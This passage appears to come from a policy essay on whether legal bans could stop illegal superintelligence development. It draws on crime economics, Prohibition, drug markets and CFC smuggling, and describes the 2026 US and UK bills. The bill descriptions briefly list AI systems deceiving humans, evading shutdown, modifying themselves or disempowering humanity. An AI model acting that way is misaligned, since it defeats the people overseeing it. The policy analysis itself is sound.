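This case has no comparison group like the RNA papers, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the law caused. The later revival suggests that reputation mattered too. Sandberg attributes the revival to a shift in attitudes, and it began while the drugs were still in the strictest legal category. Charities paid for small trials, and by 2013 the UK Medical Research Council had agreed to fund a trial of psilocybin for depression, although the team still couldn't find a supplier. This supports PauseAI's view that a bad reputation makes it harder for a project to raise money and recruit people. But it also means researchers may come back once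 the reputation improves, even if the law stays the same.

### Research, commercial development and use

Sandberg draws a general conclusion from cases like these: "Research and commercialization is more sensitive to bans than technologies themselves." Someone who wants to use a banned product needs only a seller, but researchers usually work in the open, for institutions that obey the law, and depend on the rest of society for money and prestige. Businesses often avoid lawsuits and uncertain rules.

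The evidence that illegality drives away investors, staff and suppliers is better for research than for business. Psychedelic research collapsed while illegal use continued, and stem cell research shrank even though it remained lawful. In gambling, the listed companies left, but private companies took over their customers. The effect seems to depend more on how much the work needs banks, universities, stock exchanges and other institutions that have too much to lose by breaking the law than on whether it is research or business.

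Some of the difference may also arise because scientists publish their work while underground chemists hide theirs. Illegal research may therefore be more common than it looks.

This pattern is unfortunate for drugs, because a ban meant to reduce harmful use mostly stops the search for treatments. But if a technology could cause a catastrophe as soon as somebody completes it, development is the dangerous stage. A ban on such a technology would achieve most of its purpose by halting research and development, even if it did little to stop people using what already existed.

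### Work that needs few people and little money

Some people still innovate illegally. Sandberg credits drug producers with innovations including a new way of making the opioid fentanyl and "designer drugs" that fall just outside the legal definitions. A ban can also create demand for such products. Laws against cannabis probably encouraged chemists to develop synthetic substitutes, some of them stronger than cannabis.

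US export controls in the 1990s largely failed to contain strong encryption because people could easily carry or send the code across borders. File sharing has survived prosecutions around the world, and Sandberg still sees a high rate of innovation in hidden networks. He thinks bans do little to restrain hackers, who can work privately and spread their results easily.

None of these people needed a stock exchange listing, a patent or a large staff, so they had little to lose when their work became illegal. They also built on science that others had published lawfully, which saved them much of the development cost.

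The number of people a project needs may matter as much as its budget. Suppose 1,000 people have the right skills and 5 per cent of them would work illegally for the pay on offer. That leaves 50 potential recruits, which is enough for a project that needs five specialists but too few for one that needs 200. If better methods cut the necessary team from 200 to 40, the larger project could fill its posts without anyone becoming more willing to break the law.

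## What punishment and detection add

In the $5 billion example, nobody enforced the ban, and falling development costs made illegal building profitable after about eighteen months. Enforcement can lengthen that delay, under some conditions indefinitely.

### Crime as a calculation

Economists usually analyse enforcement with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker proposed that someone commits a crime when he expects it to leave him better off than anything else he could do with his time and money, much as a shopkeeper decides whether to open a second shop. Let Y be the offender's takings, f the punishment expressed in money and p the chance of conviction. U measures how much he values a given sum. Crime then gives him an expected utility of

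pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

If he cares only about the average outcome, this simplifies to Y − pf, and doubling the fine deters him as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Fines are much cheaper than police, so a government that took this version literally would catch only a few offenders and impose ruinous fines on them. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the punishment. His model gives that result if offenders enjoy risk.

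The illegal builder is worse off than Becker's offender, because an arrest also costs him his sales. Suppose that he has a 50 per cent chance of arrest (p = 0.5) and that the punishment is worth $1 billion to him (S). Without enforcement he could expect $1 billion from illegal sales, so his expected gain is now

(1 − 0.5) × $1 billion − 0.5 × $1 billion = 0

This excludes the development cost F, so building loses money however cheap development becomes. Only a larger illegal market or weaker enforcement could make it profitable.

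In this calculation, raising the chance of arrest deters the builder more than raising the penalty by the same proportion. Increasing p, the chance of arrest, by a tenth, from 50 to 55 per cent, lowers his expected gain by $100 million, while increasing S, the penalty, by a tenth lowers it by only $50 million. A government that catches few builders needs much larger penalties. To hold the expected gain at zero, S would have to be $9 billion if the chance of arrest were 10 per cent, and $99 billion if it were 1 per cent.

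### Catching people works better than long sentences

Research on ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and concluded that the certainty of capture deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Making long prison sentences even longer has little effect. For example, the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending by young offenders in Florida fell by only about 2 per cent when they turned 18, even though they then faced much longer sentences.

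Harsher sentences have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third, reduced felony arrests in that group by 17 to 20 per cent. But *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a later review by Aaron Chalfin and McCrary, again found much better evidence that police deter crime than that harsher sentences do. It also found that crime falls when people have good lawful jobs available, which fits the earlier point that researchers with other profitable work will leave a forbidden project first.

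Most of this research concerns theft and violence, often by young men acting on impulse. A company planning a project worth billions has lawyers and several years to think, so it may give more weight to the length of a sentence. There is less research on companies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies of corporate crime and found the clearest benefits where regulators combined several measures, and little evidence that punishment alone achieved much. All these findings also mainly concern changes to existing penalties. They give a government little reason to replace a twenty-year sentence with a forty-year one, but they don't imply that introducing a twenty-year sentence would be useless.

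Nagin adds that police deter best when their presence makes a crime look likely to fail, like a guard outside a bank. A ban on a dangerous technology needs the same kind of deterrence, because an investigation afterwards would come too late.

The chance of early detection depends partly on how many people know about the project and how long it takes. If each of 200 employees has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. With 40 employees, the chance falls to 33 per cent. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the project in any year, they have a 49 per cent chance of finding it if it takes three years, but only 20 per cent if it takes one. Better methods that need fewer people or less time could therefore lower p as well as F, although inspectors who can trace AI chips may be more likely to find the project.

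### Fines that nobody can collect

A $9 billion fine has its full deterrent effect only on a company that has $9 billion. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, because harm beyond their assets costs them nothing. A haulier worth £1 million whose lorry might do £100 million of damage has no financial reason to worry about the other £99 million. Shavell was writing about liability for accidents, but the same limit applies to fines.

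Spending on development reduces what a court can take from an illegal builder. A company that starts with $5.5 billion and spends $5 billion on development has only $500 million left to seize. The high development cost still helps, because it keeps poor companies out, and the rich companies that can afford the project often have other assets that a court could seize. But this protection weakens as development gets cheaper. When the development cost, F, falls to $560 million, a company with $600 million can finish the machine and have just $40 million left to lose.

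Prison is the usual answer when offenders have too little money for fines to deter them. Shavell argued in a separate 1985 paper that the state needs punishments other than fines in such cases. A prison sentence falls on the managers personally, even if their company is bankrupt.

However, courts cannot punish anyone after a catastrophe that has destroyed them. Fines and prison sentences for completing the system would therefore deter only people who expected the courts and police to survive. Someone who expects either spectacular success or death has little reason to fear even a very high penalty.

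The law therefore has to punish attempts. *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (Shavell, 1990) argues more generally that punishing attempts increases deterrence without raising the maximum penalty, because it gives the state more occasions to punish. For a catastrophic technology, attempts may be the only such occasions, so the p in the builder's calculation should be the chance of arrest before completion.

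The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if a small crime carries the same punishment as a large one, the offender may as well commit the large one. Punishing attempts can create this problem, because a builder who already faces twenty years for starting has no legal reason to stop halfway. A lighter sentence for people who stop and report themselves would give him a reason, and would probably encourage his staff to report him too.

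### One success among many attempts

Even a very high deterrence rate may leave too many builders. Suppose that 1,000 teams are capable of the project and that each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of completing it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

With only 10 such teams, the overall chance is about 1 per cent. A government that can't reduce the number of capable teams would have to cut each team's chance to about one in 100,000 to reach the same 1 per cent.

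The guess by Yudkowsky and Soares that a research ban would deter 99.9 per cent of people is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If a ban deterred each of 1,000 teams with that probability and every undeterred team succeeded, the chance of at least one success would again be 63 per cent. The risk also accumulates over time, so a permanent ban needs a much lower annual chance of failure than a temporary one. If each team had a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in any one year, even 10 teams would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success within a century.

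Independence is a strong assumption, because the teams face many of the same obstacles. For example, it may be impossible to build the system with smuggled hardware. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is possible, and that if it is, each team has a 1 per cent chance of success. Each team's overall chance is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. That is still frighteningly high, and if the project is possible, about ten teams would succeed. A leaked method would be worse, since it would raise every team's chance at once.

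Advocates can also reply that the few people a ban doesn't deter will lack money, as Yudkowsky and Soares say of researchers cut off from academic funding. If 0.1 per cent of teams defy the ban and one in twenty of those succeeds, the risk with 1,000 teams falls from 63 to about 5 per cent. This is a good reply while development is expensive, but people who defy a ban aren't a random sample. Fines matter least to people with little to lose, who probably can't afford the project, and to patrons rich enough to treat a fine as another expense. The reply therefore works only if the ban deters or catches the rich patrons, and it weakens as F falls.

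### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

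Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, changed their description of superintelligence during September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first described it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, their press release (in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*) described it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

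The later wording is narrower, but it still covers more than AI that is substantially better than people at nearly everything. It would ban a system that slightly outperformed people in most fields, even if that system endangered nobody. Dean Ball objects to this kind of result.

The ban covers an unusually wide range of acts. It would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists owning and funding it. The funding ban matters most to the market argument, because an investor with a hundred lawful holdings would risk prosecution for one illegal stake.

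The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Banning these precursors would let prosecutors act before anyone has built a superintelligence, but a broad reading of "deceive humans" might cover systems that companies already sell.

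A separate pause would apply to AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of a new department could adjust every year. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy ones they hadn't yet released. The pause would begin immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter, and they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

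The number of operations is a useful trigger because inspectors can measure it during training, when they can't easily tell whether the system will eventually outperform humans. But algorithms keep getting more efficient, so the department would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch equally dangerous projects.

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a seat in the president's cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence.

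The penalties vary with a person's role. Company decision-makers and individuals working outside a company could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly violating certain provisions. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove only that a defendant ignored a serious risk of breaking the law, not that he meant to build a superintelligence. Employees who don't make decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. It could also face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. Sanders and Casar would apply these penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and they compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

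Dissolution would be a powerful threat to a large company. In a hypothetical case where its lawful business is worth $200 billion, a 5 per cent chance of dissolution is an expected penalty of $10 billion, ten times what the builder in the example could expect from illegal sales. A company that exists only to build the forbidden system has no other business to lose, so dissolution adds almost nothing to the seizure of its assets, though its managers would still face prison.

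For ordinary staff, the ten-year ban on working in AI would work mainly by raising wages. If a specialist earns $500,000 a year more in AI than she could elsewhere, the ban would cost her $5 million. If she sees a 10 per cent chance of being banned, she will want about $500,000 extra to join the project. For 200 specialists, the extra pay would total $100 million, which is 2 per cent of a $5 billion development cost but 18 per cent of a $0.56 billion one. Many specialists would presumably refuse whatever the pay.

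Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Workers like them might well refuse to join an illegal project or report one they knew about, but a few endorsements can't show how common such workers are. Roll Call reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

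The bill is still in committee. The Los Angeles Times said in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, that it was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both houses in the 3 November elections, HK01 reported, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, urged her party to make the ban and the pause a priority from the first day. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to revive this one when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

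But Donald Trump would still be president, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. If he vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two thirds of the votes in each house to override him.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a similar proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in the UK parliament shortly before the American one. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the UK bill. It would ban the development of superintelligence, restrict and monitor its precursors, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban on developing, deploying and operating it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

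Sobel's bill would create new criminal offences, with possible penalties including "large fines or imprisonment". The American bill sets a maximum prison sentence of 20 years and also makes dissolution a possible penalty, which puts a company's whole business at risk. A large enough fine could deter a rich company just as well, but a company that had already spent its money on development could not pay it.

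The two bills also define superintelligence differently. The British definition covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. It doesn't depend on outperforming people at most tasks, so a brilliant but harmless mathematical system could remain legal. That partly answers Ball's objection, and it would leave companies more lawful products to sell. But a court would find it harder to judge whether an unfinished system will be able to subvert the authorities than to check how much computation went into it. If prosecutors waited until the system was finished, its owner might be able to use it to avoid arrest.

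Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law, because parliament gives them little time and the government seldom supports them.

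## How large illegal markets become: alcohol, drugs and CFCs

Fines, prison and raids reduce what an illegal builder can expect to keep from W, the profit on his illegal sales. In the $5 billion example, W was $2 billion, an invented figure equal to a twentieth of the profit from lawful sales. If illegal sales could earn half the lawful profit, building would pay from the first day unless the police had a good chance of catching the builder. The case for a ban therefore depends on how large illegal markets become.

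Illegal markets grow large when buyers want the banned product enough to pay more and take risks for it. They stay small when shops sell a legal substitute that works nearly as well, because few people will pay a smuggler more than the shop charges. Their size also depends on how cheaply sellers can make the product and how easily police can see them making it. For example, a still hidden in a cellar is harder to find than a poppy field, which is visible from the air.

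### When a smaller trade takes more money

Suppose raids and arrests double the price of a drug and purchases fall by 20 per cent. Users who bought 100 doses at £10 each now buy 80 at £20, so the trade's revenue rises by 60 per cent, from £1,000 to £1,600.

Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand. The table shows the effect of doubling the price at several elasticities, assuming each stays constant as the price rises.

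| Price elasticity of demand | Fall in purchases | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 20% | +60% |
| 0.5 | 29% | +41% |
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 2 | 75% | −50% |

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) apply this to the war on drugs in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. They warn that there are no reliable estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs, because data on prices and sales are scarce. Most estimates are below 1, typically about one half, but they vary widely, and demand for addictive goods may respond more in the long run. If the elasticity is one half, a campaign that doubled the price would cut drug use by 29 per cent and increase users' spending by 41 per cent.

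Their model assumes many competing sellers with the same costs. Let c be the cost of supplying one dose lawfully, A the extra cost of hiding the trade and doing without courts, p the chance that the authorities catch the seller and confiscate the dose, and S the punishment per dose. Competition pushes the price down to the expected cost of each dose that gets through:

(c + A + pS) / (1 − p)

If c is £10, A is £2, p is one in five and S is £20, the price is £16 divided by 0.8, or £20. Enforcement has doubled it, as in the example. A seller makes £8 on a dose that gets through and loses £32 on one that the police catch. Four doses get through for every one that doesn't, so sellers break even on average.

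A harsher punishment raises the profits of sellers who don't get caught. If the punishment S rises to £40 and sellers hide no more carefully than before, the price rises to £25 and a seller who isn't caught makes £13 a dose. The average profit is still zero, because those who get caught lose more.

The market argument depends on profit rather than revenue, because an illegal builder has to repay his development cost from profit. A trade can take in billions of pounds while competition leaves its sellers no profit. The first builder of a new machine would have no competitors, so he could charge far more than each sale cost him. But enforcement would not raise his revenue as it does the drug trade's. Becker and colleagues point out that a monopolist always sets his price where the price elasticity of demand is above 1, since below that he could earn more by charging more.

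Suppose only one builder could supply a technology, and the elasticity of demand for it is 2. His most profitable price is then twice his cost per sale. If enforcement doubles that cost, he doubles his price, loses three quarters of his sales and earns half as much as before. So the paradox of the drug trade, in which more enforcement brings in more money, is not a good objection to banning such a technology.

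Becker and colleagues, who are critics of the war on drugs, calculate that if the price elasticity of demand is one half, the war is worth fighting only if drug use does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to users. They also argue that taxing a legal drug could reduce consumption by more than a ban, partly because a tax brings the government money that sellers would otherwise spend on hiding. This assumes that legalising the drug wouldn't make many more people want it.

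A technology that might kill everyone would easily pass their test for a ban, provided the danger is real, but their advice on whom to pursue would have to change. To raise drug prices efficiently, they would concentrate on small, young and weak suppliers, because heavy enforcement against the most efficient ones does little to raise prices. With a dangerous machine, the police would most need to stop the most efficient builder.

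### Alcohol in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling, importing and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. There are no public figures for illegal sales, so economists have had to estimate alcohol consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Each of these measures is imperfect. The number of arrests for drunkenness depends on how strict the police are, and heavier drinking can take years or decades to cause cirrhosis, a liver disease.

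"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that drinking in the United States first fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent over the next several years. Consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and only later returned to roughly its old level. By the end, the law itself may have been reducing drinking very little.

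According to Becker and colleagues, most lawful brewers and distillers left the business, and producers who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. The recovery therefore did not depend on the original producers. Something similar happened in online gambling, where privately owned sites took over the customers of publicly listed companies.

Later estimates of the ban's effect are mostly smaller. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition may even have increased drinking. He suggests that drinkers may have cared little about the price, or that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as a forbidden pleasure. He also suggests that illegal suppliers may have avoided taxes and regulations so cheaply that prices hardly rose, and he finds some support for this in the data. In the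 formula above, a low A and a low p would keep the price close to c, and escaping a tax could lower it further.

Dills and Miron (2003) compared deaths from cirrhosis across states in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* and found a clearer benefit. The national ban reduced these deaths by about 10 to 20 per cent, but state bans had almost no effect. Some of the national decline in cirrhosis came before 1920, and they think earlier federal measures against alcohol, among other causes, may have contributed to it.

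Estimates of Prohibition's effect on drinking differ partly because consumption was already falling before the ban. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, a critique published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that consumption per person had been falling since 1910 and reached its lowest point in the depression of 1921. Comparing the early 1920s with the years before the First World War therefore overstates the ban's effect, because some of the difference is due to the earlier decline and the depression. The critique cites an older estimate, by Clark Warburton, that alcohol purchases in 1927–30 were perhaps 20 per cent lower than in 1911–14. It also says that drinking would probably have passed its old level even without repeal, but this is a guess because the ban did not last long enough to test it.

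On any of these estimates, more than half of the market survived. If illegal sales of the $5 billion machine earned 60 per cent of the $40 billion profit it would make lawfully, they would bring in $24 billion, far more than the $10 billion an illegal builder needs to break even. But alcohol is about as hard to suppress as any good. People can make it with sugar, yeast and a bucket, no lawful drink has the same effect, and millions of people already drank regularly in 1920.

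### Drugs

Governments have prohibited the production, sale and often the possession of many drugs for decades, and the market is still growing. An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, a record, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). This is 34 per cent more than in 2014. The share of people who use drugs grew by 20 per cent, according to *List of findings* from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and population growth accounts for the rest. Chloé Carpentier, who led the work on UNODC's latest annual report, said at its launch that part of the increase is also due to better data, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

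The total overstates the illegal market, because 256 million of these people used cannabis, which several countries and many American states now allow. Cocaine has no comparable legal market, and its production has more than quadrupled in ten years to about 4,000 tonnes, according to *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine*, from UNRIC, a UN information office. When cocaine became harder to bring into Europe through Antwerp and Rotterdam, traffickers moved to smaller ports further south.

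Governments punish many people for drug offences without deterring the rest. According to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026*, courts worldwide convicted about 2.2 million people of these offences in 2024, or roughly one for every 150 users. Use or possession accounted for about two thirds of the people whom the authorities formally dealt with for drug crimes, so suppliers were a minority.

Afghanistan shows how far a government can cut drug production that is easy to see. In 2022 the Taliban banned growing opium poppies, the raw material of heroin. By 2025 the area under poppies had fallen from about 232,000 hectares to 10,200, according to Dawn's *Opium cultivation down 20pc in Afghanistan, UN says* (2025). Opium output that year was 296 tonnes, compared with more than 6,000 in the year before the ban.

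Opium prices were still five times their pre-ban average, but the 2025 harvest earned farmers only about a quarter of what the pre-ban harvest would have earned at that average price. The very large fall in production outweighed the rise in price, partly because buyers had other suppliers. *Global opioid market at a 'turning point', says UNODC* (Drink and Drugs News, 2026) reports that Myanmar more than doubled its production to over 1,000 tonnes. Traffickers had also stockpiled opium before the ban, so they could sell it at several times the old price.

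World opium production in 2025 was more than 70 per cent below its 2022 level, but use of opiates, the drugs that come from the poppy, has barely changed, largely because of the stockpiles. UNODC estimates that 0.57 per cent of the population used opiates in 2024, compared with 0.61 per cent in 2020. Carpentier expected the stockpiles to last until the end of 2026 and a major shortage to follow in 2027, so it is too early to say how far the ban will reduce opiate use.

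### Do bans make drugs stronger?

Carpentier worried most that synthetic opioids would replace Afghan opiates. The synthetic drugs include fentanyl and two newer groups, nitazenes and orphines, which are often stronger. Police and customs officers in western and central Europe, a major market for Afghan heroin, have recently seized far more nitazenes, and nitazenes have killed hundreds of people there.

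Critics of prohibition have long argued that bans push traffickers towards stronger drugs. Suppose that smuggling a parcel costs £1,000 in bribes and risk, whatever is inside. If the parcel holds 1,000 doses of heroin, smuggling adds £1 to the cost of each dose. If it holds 50,000 doses of a drug fifty times as strong, smuggling adds 2p. If stricter border checks doubled the cost of smuggling, each dose of heroin would cost another £1, but each dose of the stronger drug would cost only another 2p. A chemist can also make synthetic opioids indoors, without poppy fields that a government could destroy.

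The Afghan ban fits this account because synthetic opioids spread in Europe as the supply of opium collapsed. *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), by IDPC, a network of groups that oppose punitive drug policies, argues more broadly that illegal markets keep adapting to law enforcement. It cites the 755 new psychoactive substances that countries reported in 2024, some of them designed to fall outside the law.

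But prohibition can't be the whole explanation. Nearly every country bans the unlicensed sale of fentanyl, yet UNODC finds that more than 99 per cent of fentanyl seizures happen in North America. Synthetic opioids had been killing people there many years before the Taliban banned opium. Deaths fell in both Canada and the United States in 2024, although the drugs remained illegal. The plant-based cocaine trade has boomed under the same prohibition that supposedly favours synthetic drugs.

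There is better evidence for the narrower claim that when a government cuts off one source of a drug and users still want the effect, traffickers look for a substitute that is easier to make and hide. If the same happened with a forbidden technology, a crackdown on large, visible projects would encourage builders to find methods that need less equipment. But drug traffickers had customers to pay for the switch, and they could use chemistry that others had already worked out.

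### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the production and trade of CFCs. They later agreed to end both for nearly all uses, but people could keep using the refrigerators they already had.

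The Montreal Protocol gave people few reasons to break it. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, so a refrigerator maker could change the gas and keep its customers. Poorer countries got later deadlines, and in the 1990s richer countries began paying into a fund that covers the extra cost of changing over. Smuggling still flourished that decade. Rich countries had stopped making most CFCs by 1996, but many people owned cars and refrigerators that ran on them, and refilling an old air conditioner was cheaper than converting it. Factories in countries with later deadlines could still legally make the gas that smugglers resold. As the old machines wore out and those deadlines arrived, demand and supply both shrank.

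By 2010 lawful production for such uses had ended everywhere. The concentration of CFC-11, the gas used to make foam, should then have fallen faster and faster as less of the gas remained in old foam to escape. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found from measurements at remote sites around the world that the decline had instead slowed. CFC-11 lasts about 57 years in the atmosphere, so if all emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by nearly 2 per cent a year. It fell by 0.85 per cent a year in the decade after 2002, and by only 0.4 per cent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

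The simplest explanation was that someone was releasing more CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. Changes in high-altitude winds could account for up to half of this increase. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, as would be expected from a new source in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 levels in autumn air at an observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

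They also considered whether the gas came from old foam in demolished buildings. That would have required the world's stock of foam and equipment to release its gas twice as fast as 15 years earlier, which they thought improbable. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. The region accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of it, mainly from the provinces of Hebei and Shandong, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. In 2018 the agency, a campaign group, had already found that illegal use of the gas was widespread among Chinese foam makers.

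*A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, from Inside Climate News, reported that the Chinese government then cracked down on production. CFC-11 concentrations fell faster again in 2019 and 2020, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka and others, 2021). In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), Park, Prinn and Rigby date the drop in production to 2017–2018, so some of it may have come before the world learned of the problem in May 2018. They think the world has avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists raised the alarm and China's government and industry acted in time.

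The CFC ban has been a great success at protecting the ozone layer. Even when illegal production was highest, CFC-11 emissions were less than a fifth of their late-1980s peak, and most came from old foam and equipment. But the illegal producers escaped public exposure for about five years, even though their CFC-11 was getting into the air, where scientists were already measuring it. The ozone layer could withstand five years of cheating, but a single undetected project might be enough to defeat the purpose of a ban on a catastrophic technology.

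Foam makers used most of the illegal gas to blow insulation, which they could sell as an ordinary building product rather than on an illegal consumer market. The builders who bought the insulation and the families who lived with it didn't need to know about the gas. Park and colleagues estimate that foam and other products in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, probably because of the recent production.

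Lawful substitutes limited the profit from illegal CFCs. Suppose a foam maker can buy a lawful gas for £3 a kilogram or illegal CFC-11 for £2 (the prices are invented). He saves £1 a kilogram by breaking the law. He would have no reason to pay more than £3 for CFC-11, so its seller could not keep raising the price to cover the risk of arrest. A drug dealer can keep raising his price to cover that risk when his customers have no lawful alternative.

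### A product with no users yet

People already knew how to make all of these goods when governments banned them. An illegal distiller had no development costs to recover, so the price only had to cover the cost of making the next bottle. Such a trade can survive indefinitely on thin profits. The persistence of illegal alcohol and cocaine is therefore weak evidence that illegal sales could finance a long, expensive project with an uncertain result.

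An unbuilt technology also has no established customers or suppliers. Demand for illegal alcohol, drugs and CFCs came mostly from habits and equipment that people had acquired while the goods were legal, and a ban passed before the first sale prevents that kind of demand from forming. There are also no smugglers who already know the routes and the buyers. The builder would have to create a market in secret, where he can't advertise and his customers can't easily check that the product works.

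This advantage is smaller if the builder can sell what the technology produces. The owner of a forbidden AI system could sell companies the kinds of software, scientific research and legal advice they already buy. He could do so under an ordinary company name, much as the foam makers sold insulation, and his customers would not have to knowingly break the law. His W could then come close to lawful profits, limited mainly by how much he could sell without anyone asking how he produced it. Lawful AI systems that did the same work nearly as well would reduce what he could charge.

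Inspectors can detect illegal CFC production from gas in the air and opium production from poppy fields. They would have neither clue when looking for an illegal AI developer, though they might find one by tracing smuggled AI chips.

Afghan opium farmers lost about three quarters of their revenue, and a cut of roughly that size would be enough to stop someone from building the $5 billion machine illegally. If legal profits would have been $400 billion instead of $40 billion, the ban would have to remove more than 97.5 per cent of them, far more than Prohibition achieved even in its first years.

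## Technologies that stayed unbuilt after a ban

Governments banned human cloning before anyone was selling it, whereas alcohol, cocaine and CFCs were already on sale when they were banned. Nearly thirty years after scientists cloned a sheep, there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. This history makes cloning a closer match for superintelligence than those products are, and Max Tegmark cites it as a case in which stigma and bans overcame the incentive of a very large market.

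A technology can stay unbuilt after a ban for reasons that have little to do with the law. It may be too hard to make, few people may want it, or the people who could make it may find it disgusting. If the expected lawful profit, qV, was below the development cost, F, from the start, the project would have lost money anyway, so the ban doesn't explain why nobody built it.

### Why unwanted technologies make bans look good

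Counting the banned technologies that stayed unbuilt can overstate how well bans work, because some would have stayed unbuilt anyway. Suppose governments ban 20 technologies, of which 16 would never have made money and four would have made a great deal, and the bans stop one of those four. The bans made a difference to only one technology, although 17 remain unbuilt. Counting all 17 as successes gives a success rate of 85 per cent, but in this example a government that wants to ban something lucrative should expect to succeed one time in four.

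Lists of successful bans have a selection problem because they include many technologies that nobody would have built anyway, and these look the same as the ones a ban stopped. Weak demand after a ban also doesn't prove that demand would have been weak without it, since an early ban can keep people from ever seeing the product and learning to want it. Judging a case requires some evidence of what people would have paid and whether the technology would have worked.

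### Human cloning

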